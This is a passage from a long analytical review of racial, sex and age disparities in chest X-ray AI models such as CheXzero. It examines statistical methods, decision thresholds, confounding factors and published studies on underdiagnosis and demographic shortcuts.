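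The smallest P value such a test can produce depends on the length of the lists. If the lists held one number per image, for eight images of Black women and about 120 of white men, the P value could not fall below about 10⁻¹², even if every number in one list exceeded every number in the other. A P value of 10⁻²⁰⁶ therefore cannot reflect the number of patients in the comparison.

The test probably compared about 1,000 resampled gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the dataset, at random with replacement and each as large as the original, and measured the gap in each. No other procedure in their methods section would produce enough gaps for the test. The article does not describe the test's input, so this is an inference from the reported methods.

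If the tests treated each resample as an independent observation, the P values provide little evidence about patients. All the resamples draw on the same small group of people, and researchers can generate as many as they like. Using 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 would shrink a P value of 10⁻²⁰⁶ to about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ without any additional X-rays.

The same reading makes it possible to estimate how strong the evidence really is. Let *q* be the chance that a random gap from the model's list is larger than a random gap from the radiologists' list. For two lists of 1,000, the test converts *q* into a standardized score,

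z = 77.4 × (q − 0.5)

and then converts *z* into a P value. A P value of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ corresponds to a *z* of 30.6 and so to a *q* of 0.90. The table gives the results of this calculation for all four comparisons.

| Groups compared | Reported P value | Share of pairs in which the model's gap is larger (q) | Remaining share (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 81% | 19% |
| Over 80 and 18 to 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 78% | 22% |
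| White and Black patients | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹³ | 76% | 24% |
| White men and Black women | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ | 90% | 10% |

If the resampled gaps roughly follow bell curves, the last column approximates the P value of an ordinary one-sided test. On this estimate, none of the four comparisons would meet the usual 0.05 threshold, although all four point in the same direction. The evidence could be somewhat stronger, because the model and the radiologists read the same X-rays and a test that paired their answers would remove some of the noise.

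It could also be weaker, since the published intervals look too narrow. The 95% interval for the model's AUC on pleural effusion runs from 0.922 to 0.950. Tiu and colleagues, who also used 1,000 bootstrap samples, obtained 0.906 to 0.955 from 500 images of the same test set. A third more images should narrow an interval by about 13%, but the first interval is 43% narrower than theirs.

Several X-rays of one patient are not independent, so a bootstrap should resample patients, keeping all of each patient's images together. Yang and colleagues appear to have resampled single images. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured the effect of this choice across 416 chest X-ray classifiers. When they resampled whole patients instead of treating each image as independent, the group differences expected by chance were typically 1.4 times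 as large for sensitivity (1 − FNR) and 2.1 times as large for the FPR.

### Differences in how the model and the radiologists made their calls

The researchers used Youden's J to set one threshold for the model on each finding, while each radiologist judged for themselves when to call an X-ray abnormal. The threshold affects the size of the gap in missed disease between groups. Suppose the scores of sick patients follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group's curve lies 0.3 standard deviations lower. A lenient threshold that misses 5% of the higher-scoring group misses about 9% of the other, a gap of 4 points. A stricter threshold that misses 20% of the higher-scoring group misses about 29% of the other, a gap of 9 points.

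Radiologists who call more X-rays positive could therefore have smaller gaps than the model even if they are just as biased toward calling the same group healthy. The researchers could have checked for this by moving the model's threshold until its overall FPR matched each radiologist's and then comparing the gaps, but the article describes no such test.

The researchers averaged the three radiologists' results, which probably also made the radiologists look more even-handed, because individual errors partly cancel in an average. For instance, if the three had gaps of 12, −9 and 3 points, their average gap would be only 2. The model counts as a single reader, so its chance errors do not cancel in this way.

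The radiologists also had more to look at, because they labeled whole studies, which can include a front view and a side view, whereas CheXzero scored each image separately. About a quarter of the 668 images in the 500 studies are additional views, and some findings are hard to detect from the side alone. Patients well enough to stand are more likely to have a side view taken, so these harder images may be more common in younger groups. Yang and colleagues mention the mix of projections and image quality as a limitation with an unclear effect on their results.

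The study also reports larger gaps for the model than for the radiologists in VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese dataset, but that result has a different weakness. Only the dataset's 3,000 test images have the consensus labels of five radiologists, so at least 2,323 of the study's 5,323 images must come from the training portion, where three radiologists labeled each image. If the same three radiologists supplied both the readings compared with the model's and the reference labels, each was partly graded against their own vote. Under a majority rule, a radiologist could then miss a finding only when both colleagues had marked it. This would lower the radiologists' FNR in every group and leave less room for gaps between groups.

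### "No finding" in the Boston data

The evidence that CheXzero misses disease more often in Black women than in other patients comes mainly from MIMIC-CXR. The study includes 55,611 MIMIC-CXR images of Black patients. If 61% of these are of women, as in the training sample of *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, about 34,000 show Black women, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the CheXpert test set. But MIMIC-CXR has no separate panel of radiologists to compare with the model, because its labels come from the original radiology reports. It can therefore show whether the model's errors are unequal, but not whether radiologists' errors would be less unequal.

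Yang and colleagues focused on the label "no finding", for which the FPR is the share of abnormal X-rays that the model calls normal. This rate was higher for women, for patients aged 18 to 40 and for Black patients, and it rose further for some combined groups, including Black women. The text gives a number for only one gap, with the rate around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. It does not give the age gap for all patients, which would show whether the gap is wider among women.

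A sick woman of 30 may also have a single faint abnormality, while a sick woman of 85 may have several obvious ones. This difference in difficulty could account for part of the 20-point gap, even if the model did not use age.

Overdiagnosis, in which the model calls a normal X-ray abnormal, was least common in the groups whose disease it most often missed. As Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued about earlier models, this combination suggests that a model leans toward calling certain groups healthy, rather than being less accurate on their X-rays.

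X-rays of younger, female and Black patients are also more often normal in the data. According to *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), the label "no finding" applies to 63% of MIMIC-CXR images of patients aged 18 to 40 and to 23% of those of patients over 80. The figures are 43% for women and 37% for men, and 44% for Black patients and 35% for white patients.

A model that learns how often X-rays are normal in each group could produce the observed errors. For example, a faint shadow that is equally common on normal and abnormal X-rays does not help to distinguish them. Using only the patient's age, a model would estimate the chance of a normal X-ray at 63% for a young adult and 23% for someone over 80. With a shared threshold of 40%, it would classify the young patient as healthy and the older one as ill. This rule reduces the total number of errors but concentrates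 missed disease in the groups that are usually healthy.

Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between groups, both in how often each condition occurs and in the model's embeddings. But with more than 350,000 images, even tiny differences would be significant. A better test of the explanation would use patients whose recorded race is "other". Their share of "no finding" images, 50%, is the highest of any racial category, so if the explanation is right, the model should miss disease in them more often than in Black patients.

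Results for other models also suggest that the shared threshold matters. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 117 simple classifiers on the embeddings of nine publicly available image models and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. FPR (here, the rate of false alarms for specific findings) differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the classifiers, but AUC did not differ significantly in any. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

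CheXzero had very likely trained on many of these MIMIC-CXR images. In their published code, Yang and colleagues tell users to download CheXzero's released weights, and Tiu and colleagues don't mention holding back any of the dataset from training. Tiu and colleagues also say that they chose a front view when a study had several images, so many of the side views may have been new to the model. The model had already learned to match the front views to the reports that their labels come from.

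Prior exposure probably makes the model's error rates lower than they would be on new patients, and it could widen or narrow the gaps. Yang and colleagues report that the disparities were consistent across CheXpert, the NIH data and VinDr-CXR, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a by-product of training. For race, only CheXpert provides this outside check.

### Findings in the Spanish data

Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on PadChest, which has a much longer list of findings. They used the 39,053 images that physicians had labeled, and selected 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 of those images and that the model detected with an AUC of at least 0.7.

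The difference in FNR between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings. It was largest for multiple nodules, at 24.1 points. The difference between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings.

The sex gaps could be largely due to chance, because many of the groups may be small. If a finding appears in 100 images, half of them from women, and the model misses about half the cases, the measured gap will exceed 5 points about 60% of the time even when the true gap is zero. With 1,000 images, this happens about 11% of the time. Without knowing how common the 48 findings are, one cannot tell whether 31 gaps are more than chance would produce.

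The published 95% interval for the sex gap in multiple nodules runs from 22.5 to 26.0 points, which is narrow for a finding that appears in only 102 images. If those images divide evenly between the sexes, a standard formula gives an interval of about 5 to 43 points, so the true gap could be small or very large.

Chance cannot explain the age gaps in the same way. About 9% of PadChest images show patients aged 18 to 40, and 23% show patients over 80. Even for a finding with only 100 images, chance would produce a gap above 20 points only about a third of the time, yet gaps that large occurred 45 times out of 48.

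The largest age gap is less informative. It was 100 points, for "tracheostomy tube" (a breathing tube through the neck), which means the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. The label covers 163 images, so at PadChest's usual age mix about 14 would show patients aged 18 to 40. Those 14 images might come from very few people, because patients with these tubes often have repeated X-rays. The tube is also a device that a doctor inserted, so overlooking it does not leave a disease undiagnosed.

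The 48 findings are also hard to reconcile with the count from Tiu and colleagues. They tested CheXzero on the same number of physician-labeled images and required only 50 images per finding, but counted 38 findings with an AUC of at least 0.7. A stricter requirement should leave fewer findings, so the two teams must have started from different lists or worded their prompts differently.

### A second model, a supervised baseline and changes to the prompt

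Yang and colleagues list their focus on one model as a limitation, but they also ran a smaller test on KAD (Knowledge-enhanced Auto Diagnosis), a vision-language model also trained on a database of medical concepts and their relations. According to the figure captions in the 2024 preprint, this test covered four findings in MIMIC-CXR: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and a category for other pleural conditions. They report similar disparities but did not compare KAD with radiologists. Only the CheXzero results therefore support the abstract's claim that "these foundation models" underdiagnose marginalized groups more than radiologists do.

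The researchers also compared CheXzero, which was trained without disease labels, with a DenseNet, a standard image-recognition network trained with them. The comparison bears on whether a model trained without labels inherits less bias. The two had nearly the same AUC on "no finding" in the MIMIC-CXR test set, 0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the supervised network. CheXzero had smaller gaps across all attributes and tasks on that dataset, but the supervised network generally had smaller gaps on the other four.

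Yang and colleagues take the reversal as a sign of how complex fairness becomes when a model moves to new hospitals. A simpler explanation may be that CheXzero had an advantage in Boston that it didn't have elsewhere. The study describes the Boston test set, MIMIC-CXR, as unseen during training, but if it used the released CheXzero weights here too, the model had probably trained on those images as well. Either way, the results from outside hospitals don't support the idea that learning from reports makes a model fairer.

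The researchers also tried to reduce the gaps by naming the patient's group in the prompt. They replaced "The patient has pneumonia" with sentences such as "The female patient has pneumonia", with a matching negative version. The gaps shrank for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

The scoring formula may explain why the effect is so uneven. The word "female" changes the score only if it affects the image's match with the two sentences differently, and nothing in the training controls the size or direction of that difference. The prompt then acts like a separate, unchosen threshold for each group. A hospital that wanted to adjust for groups could set such thresholds directly and would then know how large the adjustment was.

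### What "missed by radiologists" can mean

None of the radiologists in the human comparisons reviewed the model's diagnoses. For the diagnostic benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used annotations that came with the CheXpert and VinDr-CXR datasets. The three CheXpert readers had annotated the X-rays for Irvin and colleagues, who published that dataset in 2019, three years before CheXzero appeared. The three radiologists at the University of Washington only guessed patients' demographics from 480 other X-rays.

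The statement that radiologists missed the bias can therefore mean that their own diagnoses were less unequal than CheXzero's, or that they could hardly tell a patient's race from an X-ray. It cannot mean that they examined CheXzero's answers and found nothing wrong. The comparison also does not treat radiologists as unbiased. Yang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that radiologists "too can manifest biases when evaluating over diverse subgroups", but they left this passage out of the published article.

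A radiologist who reviewed CheXzero's answers on the 666 images would have had little chance of noticing a problem with Black women. About 340 of the images show an enlarged cardiomediastinum, and eight or nine of those are likely to be of Black women. Suppose the model missed half of the cases in Black women and a quarter of the rest. The reviewer would find about 86 missed cases, four of them in Black women. Nothing would set those four apart unless the reviewer knew the patients' race, and even then there would be only four cases to suggest a pattern.

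## Comparisons across many models and hospitals

Chest X-ray models missed disease at unequal rates before CheXzero existed. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet models separately on labeled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection, and a pool of all three containing 707,626 images. For each dataset, they trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged the results. The models received only the image, and the researchers used the same threshold for every patient. They then measured how often the models predicted "no finding" for patients whose labels showed a disease.

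In MIMIC-CXR, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the pooled data. In the NIH data, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the estimate for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images.

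The models often missed disease at even higher rates in groups defined by more than one trait. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid. Lotfinia and colleagues later found a gap of 12.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates across four groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results.

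Sick patients whom the models cleared were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. If a group's illnesses are harder to see, its sick patients could therefore be cleared more often even if the model treated every group alike.

### The dispute over the cause

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the experiment could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. Patient groups in these datasets differ in age and in how often they are ill. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of younger women. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in such data, even if the same shadow indicates the same disease in everyone. Developers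 can correct for this by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

Labels that are wrong more often in one group are a harder problem. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and 20 in each group show only faint signs of it. Radiologists report the faint cases in group A but overlook them in group B, so the labels mark those 20 group B patients as healthy. A model that has learned to miss the same 20 patients matches every label and appears fair. A better model that detects all 200 sick patients appears biased, because its 20 mismatches with the labels are all in group B. The only sure remedy is for experts to relabel the images.

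In this example, the better model would appear to raise too many false alarms in group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the groups whose disease the models missed, so such errors in the test labels do not easily explain their result. Differences in age and disease frequency explain it better.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounding factor, such as age, differs between the groups and also affects the errors. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, patients aged 60 or older account for 81% of X-rays from people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, but only 28% from people with Medicaid. Within hospitals, false-positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. When the researchers compared only patients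 of similar age, that number fell to 18, partly because the groups became smaller. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of their results because of the age difference.

According to a summary in the trade magazine The Pathologist, they accepted several of their critics' points, including the effect of disease frequency and the problems with automatic labels, but insisted that developers must address the biases in these datasets before hospitals use the models. Their original article had also argued that a group is worse off when a model misses its disease more often, even if this happens because fewer of its members are ill. Bernhardt and colleagues did not suggest that the models were fair. The two sides disagreed about the cause of the gaps, which determines how to fix them.

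### Test sets matched for age and disease

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the objection about age and disease frequency. They trained a DenseNet on each of the two American datasets that record race and set its threshold to give an overall FPR of 20%. They measured the errors in each racial group, then drew new test sets at random from the same images, in which the groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same frequency of disease. The table gives each error rate before and after matching.

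| Error rate | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Sick patients called "no finding", CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Missed pleural effusions, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |
| Missed pleural effusions, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |

Matching removed most of the racial gap for "no finding". The underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among sick patients, so a group's rate does not rise merely because fewer of its members are sick. Matching must therefore have changed which sick patients were counted, probably by giving more weight to older Black patients with more obvious disease. This explains the original gap but does not make it harmless, because among the patients who came to the Boston hospital, the model reported "no finding" for 25% of the sick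 Black patients and 19% of the sick white patients.

The gap for pleural effusion remained after matching at both hospitals. In the Boston data, the model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, and its AUC was slightly higher for them than for white patients (0.90 and 0.89). It evidently tended to classify Black patients as healthy, but was no worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in that group. At Stanford, its AUC was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients, so the model there was also somewhat worse at telling sick Black patients from healthy ones.

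Glocker and colleagues then tested each model at the other hospital to see whether the training data had caused the gaps. Models trained on either hospital's X-rays gave "no finding" to 25% of sick Black patients in Boston and 23% at Stanford. They suggest that the makeup of the test sets, rather than bias in the models, may cause the gaps. But Black patients were younger and more often had normal X-rays in both training sets, so both models could have learned the same association.

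### How one threshold produces unequal errors

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more disease in one of them. To see how, suppose the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and those of sick patients follow N(2, 1). The model calls a patient sick at a score of 1 or more. This threshold is one standard deviation below the average sick patient and one above the average healthy patient, so the model misses 15.9% of the sick and gives false alarms for 15.9% of the healthy.

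Now lower every score in one group by 0.4. The threshold is only 0.6 standard deviations below that group's average sick patient, and the FNR rises to 27.4%. It is 1.4 standard deviations above the average healthy patient, and the FPR falls to 8.1%. The AUC does not change, because for curves of this shape it depends only on the distance *d* between their means:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The distance is 2 in both groups, so the AUC is 0.92 in both. The last column of the table shows a different problem, in which only the sick patients' scores are lower.

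| | Reference group | All scores lower by 0.4 | Only sick patients' scores lower by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 15.9% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| FPR | 15.9% | 8.1% | 15.9% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Errors with the group's best balanced threshold | 15.9% each | 15.9% each | 21.2% each |

The share of missed disease is the same in the last two columns, so an auditor who looks only at that measure cannot tell the two problems apart. If all of a group's scores are lower, a threshold of 0.6 for that group restores both error rates. No threshold can restore both when only the sick patients' scores are lower, so the group then needs a better model.

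A uniform shift can have many causes. The patients in one group may be younger, technicians may take their images differently, or the model may have learned that people who look like them are usually healthy. The model may therefore still be using race or sex even if two groups differ only at the threshold.

### Foundation models and image-text models

Developers hope that training foundation models on large, varied collections will make the models more reliable for everyone. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* tested this with a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Its owners do not release the model, but users can submit images and train their own classifiers on the embeddings they receive. Glocker and colleagues trained three such classifiers of increasing complexity on CheXpert and compared them with their DenseNet on matched test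 sets.

The classifiers did worse than the DenseNet overall and had larger differences between groups. For "no finding", Youden's J (1 − FNR − FPR) was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. A uniform shift in scores can explain part of these drops. In the example above, moving all scores down by 0.4 lowers J from 0.68 to 0.64. But such a shift doesn't explain why the gaps in AUC were also larger than the DenseNet's, because it leaves AUC unchanged.

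The study does not establish that pretraining on a large collection caused the problem. The researchers trained all of the DenseNet's weights on the Stanford X-rays but kept the foundation model's weights frozen. More than 700,000 of the foundation model's training images came from India, which the researchers think may have contributed to the racial differences. They examined only one foundation model, which was trained on disease labels rather than by matching images with reports.

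Sourget and colleagues tested six image-text models, including CheXzero, on zero-shot classification of six conditions in 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images. CheXzero's mean AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 for MedCLIP and 0.81 for MedImageInsight. Performance differed clearly by age group but much less by sex and race. Results for Asian patients were sometimes far better or worse than for other patients, probably because few Asian patients had each condition.

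These results seem milder than those of Yang and colleagues, who found that CheXzero missed disease more often in women and Black patients, but the two studies measured different things. Sourget and colleagues compared AUC and a measure based on precision and recall across all thresholds. Neither changes if all of one group's scores shift by the same amount. They also examined one attribute at a time, so their study provides no evidence about Black women.

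They did find evidence that such models use shortcuts. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that can make it collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. The researchers compared how well the models detected pneumothorax in NIH images when all affected patients had a drain and when none did. Five of the six models, including CheXzero, did worse without drains, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 lower on a measure based on precision and recall that is adjusted for how common the condition is. The abstract says that all six models did worse, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP.

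This is a serious weakness because patients with a drain have already received treatment, while those without one still need the diagnosis. The drain may not explain the whole difference, since doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces, which are also easier to see. The test doesn't involve demographics, but it makes it more plausible that these models would use age or race in the same way if that helped them match images to reports.

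CheXzero's zero-shot probabilities for pneumothorax also clustered around 0.5, whether or not the patient had one. Ranking patients by these scores was still useful, but when scores are so close together, a small change in the threshold can change the prediction for many patients.

### One test of ranking and thresholds in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) measured both AUC and errors at a shared threshold, in far more models than any earlier study. They tested 117 classifiers, one for each of 13 chest findings in each of nine image models (three medical and six general). They set each classifier's threshold to detect 80% of cases in a validation set and applied it to all patients. The table shows the largest difference between racial groups within each hospital, with the difference expected by chance in brackets.

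| | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in AUC | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 (4) | 6 (3) |
| Models with a significant difference in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in FNR | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

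The groups with the highest and lowest rates differed between the two hospitals. In Boston, white patients had the most false alarms in 75 models. Hispanic patients had the fewest false alarms in 89 models and the most missed findings in 61. Yang and colleagues have no separate Hispanic category and presumably count these patients as "other". At Stanford, where the comparison covered only white, Black and Asian patients, Black patients had the fewest false alarms in 68 models and the most missed findings in 69.

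A shift in scores would produce this pairing of few false alarms with many missed findings. In Boston, one racial group had both the lowest FPR and the highest FNR in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. The pattern was weaker at Stanford, with 48 models against 39 expected. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

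The last row of the table complicates this account, because no racial difference in FNR was significant even though FNR depends on the threshold just as FPR does. Sample size is a likely reason. Most X-rays lack any given finding, so FPR is calculated from many images, whereas FNR and AUC both depend on the few images that show the finding. The same lack of data could hide real differences in AUC. In the typical Boston comparison, a difference in AUC had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models tested. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the AUCs to be equal. Results from Glocker and colleagues make a large difference less likely, at least for common labels, because AUCs for "no finding" and pleural effusion varied by no more than 0.02 between racial groups on the original test sets.

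Pooling the hospitals would have been misleading. AUC differed significantly by race in 40 models when all patients were analyzed together, but in none when each hospital was analyzed separately. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones came from Stanford, so comparing the two groups largely meant comparing the hospitals.

The study also partly answers the objection of Mukherjee and colleagues. When the researchers compared only X-rays from the same hospital, taken from the same direction, of patients in the same age band, the racial difference in FPR was still significant in 88 models. Other confounding factors, such as disease severity, could still explain the difference.

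To test whether training affects the gap, Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more image models themselves. They varied the training method, balanced the racial groups in some of the training data, and removed words for race, sex and age from some of the reports. None of these changes eliminated the gap. Within hospitals, the median racial difference in FPR was 9 to 10 points for models trained on ordinary data, racially balanced data and edited reports, and about 9 points for an untrained network with random weights. The gap can therefore appear in these classifiers even when the image model has learned nothing about race. It could arise from the patients, their images or the disease labels used to train the final classifier.

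Models trained to match images with reports had some advantage. The training method significantly changed the racial difference in false positive rate in 54 cases, and in 51 of them the difference was smaller for the model trained on images and reports.

The results for sex were similar to those for race. FPR differed significantly between women and men in four of the five datasets tested, and in Boston it did so in 93 of 117 models. AUC differed significantly only in the Spanish data, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight were models for detecting an enlarged heart, and they performed better in women. Age showed a different pattern, with AUC differing significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 models and FPR in 116. Because AUC differed, changing the threshold would not be enough to equalize errors by age. This fits the clear age gaps that Sourget and colleagues found.

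### Gaps that arise by chance

Auditors often summarize unequal errors as the highest group error rate minus the lowest. This gap is almost always above zero, even for a model that treats all groups alike, because each group's rate is measured on a limited number of images and comes out a little too high or too low. Taking the highest and lowest rates picks out the sampling errors that are furthest apart.

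The effect grows with the number of groups. The table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if every group had a true FPR of 20%.

| Number of groups | 100 images without the finding per group | 400 images without the finding per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 40 | 17 points | 8.6 points |

If each of the 40 combined groups in the CheXzero study had 100 such images, an auditor comparing all the groups would expect a 17-point gap even from an unbiased model.

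Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the chance gap by drawing 1,000 random samples of patients, including all images from each sampled patient. In each sample, they subtracted each group's actual rate from its sampled rate, leaving only random variation, and then subtracted the smallest result from the largest. They counted an observed gap as significant if random variation rarely produced one as large. To check the test, they shuffled the race labels among patients, which removes any real difference between groups. The test then flagged 5% of the FPR comparisons, as it should. A simpler test that treated every image as a separate patient flagged 52%.

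They then applied a version of the simpler test to nine published studies of X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images. Of 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR between patient groups, 36 were larger than chance would explain. For the chest X-ray studies, they adjusted the test for repeated images of the same patient, and 16 of 21 differences remained significant. The 12.2-point gap from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues was among them, since chance would produce a gap of only about 3.6 points. Four of the eight differences from Glocker and colleagues remained significant.

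Only one of 34 differences in AUC between groups was significant, and none was significant under a more cautious formula. This is limited support for the idea that groups differ in error rates at the threshold and not in how well the model ranks patients, because 20 of the 34 comparisons come from a single study of pancreatic cancer. That study tested versions of one model on the same patients, and its smallest age group had only 75 cases. The chest X-ray studies supplied only eight AUC comparisons.

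One of the nine studies also included dermatologists. Their sensitivity for skin cancer differed by 44 percentage points between two skin-tone groups, but their AUC did not differ significantly. Evidently, human experts can also apply different standards to different groups.

### Whether each group should have its own threshold

If scores in one group are uniformly too low, a hospital could lower that group's threshold without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that developers and hospitals examine thresholds before they try to build a new model. Their results support this, since none of their changes to the image models removed the gap. However, they did not test any method of setting separate thresholds, so the recommendation is based on where they found the differences.

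Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues oppose the practice for several reasons. The software would need to know each patient's race, which records do not capture consistently. Small groups have too few cases to set a threshold accurately. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of thresholds. The 40 combined groups in the CheXzero study would need 40 thresholds for each finding, and adding three types of insurance would raise that to 120.

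Equalizing only the rate of missed disease is easy but may leave large differences in false alarms. A hospital can equalize both rates by choosing a threshold for each group only if every group can reach the same pair of error rates. If the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in one group at every threshold, the hospital would have to deliberately make the model worse for the other groups, for example by changing some of its answers at random, and few doctors would accept that.

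Whether to use separate thresholds is also a question of principle, and it depends on what a score means. In the earlier example, one group's scores are all lower by 0.4. If half the patients in each group are sick, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance of disease in the reference group and a 69% chance in the lower-scoring group. Under a single threshold, patients in the lower-scoring group therefore need stronger evidence of disease to be classified as sick, and a separate threshold corrects this.

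If only 31% of the lower-scoring group are sick, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance of disease in both groups. The single threshold then treats patients at equal risk the same way, but it still misses 27.4% of the sick in the lower-scoring group and 15.9% in the other. Lowering the threshold for the lower-scoring group would equalize those rates, but two patients with the same chance of disease could then receive different answers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues would still want equal rates, because the difference harms sick patients in the lower-scoring group. Someone who wants equal treatment at equal risk would keep the single threshold.

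A hospital can find out which situation it faces by checking what share of patients with a given score are ill in each group. This check works only if the labels are right. If radiologists overlook disease more often in Black patients, thresholds set from their reports will repeat the error, so Bernhardt and colleagues favor new labels in that case.

The case for separate thresholds is strongest for sex, which hospitals record routinely and for which they have thousands of cases. It is weakest for small combined groups such as Black women, although they may have the most to gain. Thresholds for race would also need local data, since the lowest-scoring group differed between Boston and Stanford. Hospitals could instead set thresholds by the direction from which technicians took the image, which requires no information about race.

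A hospital could also lower the threshold for everyone. In the worked example, moving it from 1 to 0.6 cuts missed disease from 27.4% to 15.9% in the lower-scoring group and from 15.9% to 8.1% in the reference group. This narrows the gap between the groups from 11.5 to 7.8 points, but false alarms in the reference group rise from 15.9% to 27.4%.

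## Experiments that remove demographic information from the model or the image

A racial shortcut causes unequal errors only if a model's embeddings encode race, its diagnoses depend on that information, and this dependence leads it to miss more disease in some groups. Probes test only whether the embeddings encode race, so researchers test the other two conditions by changing how much demographic information the model holds.

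### Encoding and error gaps in 3,456 networks

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) provides the strongest evidence for the whole chain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 DenseNets on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels, four attributes, six training methods, 12 sets of training options and three random starting points. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded the attribute, then compared the probe's AUC with the network's underdiagnosis gap. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps.

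| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding" | Age | 0.82 |
| "No finding" | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

For sex and race combined, the gap is the difference between white men and Black women, so this is one of the few results on shortcuts for an intersectional subgroup.

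Each correlation covers far fewer than 3,456 networks. A correlation of 0.59 with the reported P value of 0.0023 implies about 24 networks, and the other four imply between 28 and 34. For each label and attribute, the researchers trained 36 networks by the ordinary method, and they left out networks with an AUC below 0.7. The correlations therefore probably compare networks trained this way that differ in settings such as learning rate.

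Those options affect everything a network learns, so another explanation is possible. A network that had learned nothing would encode no demographics and, because its scores would be random, would miss the same share of disease in every group. As a network learns more about both patients and disease, its encoding of demographics and the gaps between groups could grow together without one causing the other. Excluding the weakest networks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it, although they write in their abstract that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts in disease classification".

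A better test would deliberately change the encoding and keep the rest of the training the same. Brown and colleagues proposed such a method, called shortcut testing, in 2023. Lotfinia and colleagues describe it as using multitask learning to assess whether shortcuts contribute to differences between groups. In multitask learning, one network learns two tasks at once, here diagnosing a disease and predicting an attribute such as age. Researchers can reward or penalize the attribute prediction to different degrees to produce a series of networks that encode age more or less strongly. If the error gap between groups grows steadily as age is encoded more strongly, the network probably uses age as a shortcut.

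### Training methods that narrow the gaps

The 2024 study also tested training methods meant to weaken shortcuts. One method rebalances the training data so that small groups appear more often. GroupDRO gives the most weight to the group that currently has the worst results. DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the embedding, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail.

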